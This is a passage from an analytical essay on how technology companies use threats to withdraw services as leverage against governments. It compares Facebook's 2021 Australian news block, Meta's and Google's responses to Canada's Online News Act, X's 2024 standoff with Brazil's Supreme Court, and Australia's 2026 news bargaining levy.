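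The payments partly support Sims's view. The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) reports that Google and Meta had made more than 30 deals by 2022, 13 of them Meta's, and that a government review considered these deals highly unlikely without the code. Press estimates put Meta's payments at around A$70 million a year. The government achieved its main aim of getting publishers paid, while Facebook avoided arbitration, the part it had objected to most. The block probably won the amendments, but it is less clear that it reduced the payments, because Frydenberg said Facebook's talks with several publishers were already well advanced when the block began.

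Facebook and the government settled quickly partly because they were arguing over money and procedure. Facebook could pay some publishers more and others less, and the government could add a month or a round of mediation to the process. There are far fewer ways to compromise on a limit on mass surveillance.

### The same threat in Canada

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta had said publicly that it would remove news if the bill passed, and it began doing so in August. The federal government had already stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram. When wildfires forced tens of thousands of people from their homes that month, ministers demanded that Meta let Canadians share news again, but it refused. Reuters reported estimates from two app-tracking firms that Canadians were spending about as much time on Facebook as before the block.

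Google also threatened to remove Canadian news but settled in November 2023. It agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption from the law. Officials had estimated that it would owe C$172 million, so the threat seems to have reduced Google's payment without Google having to block any news.

The two companies faced the same law and the same ministers, so the difference probably lies in their businesses. Easton had made this point during the Australian dispute, writing that news was "inextricably intertwined" with Google's search engine but that publishers chose to post on Facebook. A search engine that cannot find news is worse, and its users can switch to a rival in seconds. Google had also threatened to shut its search engine in Australia, as Fortune (2021) reported, but it signed deals with several large publishers before Facebook blocked news there.

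Meta may yet get what it wants in Canada. Politico reported in November 2026 that the company and the government had been close to an agreement before trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta had offered to restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two positions at a journalism organization in return for an exemption. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the talks. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), he had said earlier that month that the act and another law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped".

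Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, said she hoped the trade talks would bring news back by the end of the year. Heer (2026) wrote in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* that her telling a reporter this looked like a pressure tactic. On 2 December, Unifor, a union that represents journalists, published a letter to Miller, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), objecting to any exemption for Meta. By then, Meta's block on news was more than three years old. Murray (2026) wrote in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* that a case before Canada's communications regulator could also lead to a settlement.

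### X and Brazil

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court had ordered X (formerly Twitter) to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. In April 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company would lift the restrictions. He expected X to lose all its revenue in Brazil and have to close its office there, but wrote that "principles matter more than profit". He repeatedly attacked Moraes in posts to an enormous audience, so anyone could see if he backed down.

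X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative, but kept the service available. Brazilian law requires companies like X to have a legal representative in the country. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one and, when it did not, ordered internet providers to block the network. The block began on 30 August. People who evaded it faced fines of 50,000 reais (roughly $9,000) a day. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the order unanimously.

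The court also put pressure on Starlink, a satellite internet provider owned by Musk's company SpaceX. It froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts and later took money from Starlink and X to pay X's fines. Starlink at first refused to block X while its accounts were frozen, but later complied. The court escalated in much the same sense as Hegseth did with his order to defence contractors.

X gave in about three weeks after the block began. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. The court conceded nothing of substance, and Moraes let the service return on 8 October.

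Musk had offered to give up a large market. X had around 20 million users in Brazil, and its worldwide advertising revenue had already fallen sharply since he bought it. Brazilians could also switch to Bluesky, a small rival that gained more than two million users in the first week or so of the block. Each user who settled there made X's absence less of a problem for Brazil and more harmful to X.

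A judge also has less freedom to compromise than a minister. Frydenberg could amend a bill and call the change a clarification. If Moraes had relaxed his orders because X defied them, every other company under a court order would have had a reason to defy its own. In the terms of the worked example, his concession cost was probably so high that it hardly mattered whether he believed Musk.

### Why the results differed

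Facebook threatened to stop carrying news in Australia, which valued it much more than Facebook did. News was 4 percent of what Facebook's users saw, and the company could drop it and still sell advertising to every business in the country. A company can hold out for a long time when it gives up so little, as Meta has in Canada. Google and X put a whole service at risk, and X gave in after a few weeks without its Brazilian audience.

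The size of the market matters mainly relative to the burden of complying. Google could leave Chinese search and Meta could drop news because each earned little from what it gave up. Musk may have overestimated how long he was prepared to go without Brazil. But where a company earns little, the state may also be able to manage without it, as China could, so willingness to leave does not by itself win concessions.

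Governments differed even more in how much they minded losing a service. China preferred a censored rival, and a Brazilian court shut the service down itself. A threat to leave gives a company no leverage over a state that would rather expel it than give way. The difference between Australia and Canada is harder to explain, since Australia amended its law within a week while Canada has put up with a block for more than three years.

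Timing may explain much of the difference between the Australian and Canadian outcomes. Facebook blocked news in Australia while the bill was still before the Senate, so the government could amend the bill without repealing anything. Canada's bill was already law when the block began, and any change would have looked like a retreat. Both cases fit Schelling's advice to reach the other side before it commits itself. The Canadian block also did less accidental damage to government pages, and Google's annual payments gave ministers a benefit of the law to point to.

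Any explanation of these outcomes is tentative, because there are only four disputes and at least as many plausible explanations. Whether the company had carried out such a threat before does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Facebook had never blocked a country's news before its dispute with Australia, where it won changes. Canada passed its law in 2023, even though Facebook had by then shown that it would block news.

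All four cases also involved American companies dealing with foreign governments. The companies could leave without abandoning their home country, staff or main investors, and Meta could ask Washington for help. Anthropic could refuse to supply the Department of War, but it could not realistically leave the United States, and the US government, which was best placed to protect an American company abroad, was the one punishing it.

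### Whether acting once makes the next threat stronger

A company that deals with many governments may accept a loss in one country to discourage similar laws in others. The chain-store argument for punishing one supplier to warn the rest can also apply to such a company. Frydenberg called Australia "a proxy battle for the world" because other countries were watching to see whether the code would work. However, a Facebook representative told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, "I really don't see this as a negotiation." By this account, Facebook left because it could not work under the law.

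Other governments learn more the longer the company holds out. Suppose their officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a company would go without news for years rather than pay. Such a company would certainly start a block, but one that was only testing the government might also do so, say 60 percent of the time. Seeing a block begin therefore raises the officials' estimate only to about 63 percent. If a company that was only testing the government would start a block and keep it going for three years just 5 percent of the time, seeing one last that long raises the estimate to about 95 percent.

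Canadian officials in 2023 had seen only Meta's short news block in Australia, which ended with Meta paying publishers, and could reasonably have expected the same outcome. Australian officials later also had the Canadian example, and they took it seriously. Meta decided in 2024 not to renew its Australian deals, the national news agency AAP reported. The Treasury's 2025 paper then devoted a section to the problem that the code "provides no recourse if news is withdrawn".

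Australia believed the threat, but instead of conceding, the government looked for a way to make it useless. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026), ministers described platforms' ability to avoid the code by removing news as a limitation that a new law would fix. Parliament passed that law in August 2026. Large platforms must now pay 2.5 percent of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). They can reduce the bill by making deals with at least eight news businesses.

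A platform with A$1 billion of advertising revenue in Australia would owe A$25 million if it made no deals with news publishers. Deals with large publishers count at 150 percent of their value and deals with smaller ones at 200 percent, so the platform could cancel the whole bill by paying publishers between A$12.5 million and A$16.7 million. No single deal may offset more than a quarter of the bill. Under the old code, the platform could drop news and pay nothing. Now it would still owe A$25 million, so dropping news would cost more than making deals.

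In its latest argument against the law, Meta warned that the plan breached Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). Meta is also counting on trade talks in Canada, hoping to benefit from American pressure as Apple did when Washington objected to Britain's demand. Meta's reputation for withdrawing services may have helped it get a hearing in Ottawa, but American tariffs probably helped more.

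A company can also lose such a reputation. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees protested, and in July 2019 an executive told the US Senate that Google had ended the project. A Chinese official who had read Google's 2010 promise would have learned that it had done little to constrain the company's later leaders. Moraes might have noticed that X withheld accounts in India in February 2024 on the government's orders, while saying it disagreed with those orders.

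### Disputes that never become public

Most refusals are probably never reported. A government may drop a demand after a private conversation, or a company may comply and say nothing. Yahoo's defeat stayed secret for years, and Apple's dispute with the British government became public only through a leak.

Suppose governments make 100 such demands, 10 turn into public standoffs, and companies win changes in 3 of those. If governments quietly drop 70 of the other 90 demands, companies succeed 73 times in 100. If governments drop only 10 and companies quietly comply with the rest, companies succeed 13 times in 100. An observer who reads only the newspapers would see 3 successes in 10 standoffs in both cases.

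The disputes that become public are also unusual. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that lawsuits tend to reach trial when the result is hard to predict, because the parties settle the obvious cases. Similarly, a government has little reason to make a demand if it knows that the company will leave and that it cannot manage without the company, and a company has little reason to threaten to leave if it knows it cannot. That leaves the close cases and those in which one side misjudged the other, as Musk may have done. A factor such as market size could therefore matter a great deal overall and still seem to matter little among the standoffs that people remember.

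It is also not always clear who won. Whether Google succeeded in China depends on the definition of success, because it kept its promise but did not change the state's policy or keep the business. In Australia, the answer also depends on the date. Facebook got its amendments in February 2021, and a year later it was paying publishers tens of millions of dollars. Meta decided to stop paying in 2024, and by August 2026 it faced a levy that it could no longer avoid by removing the news.
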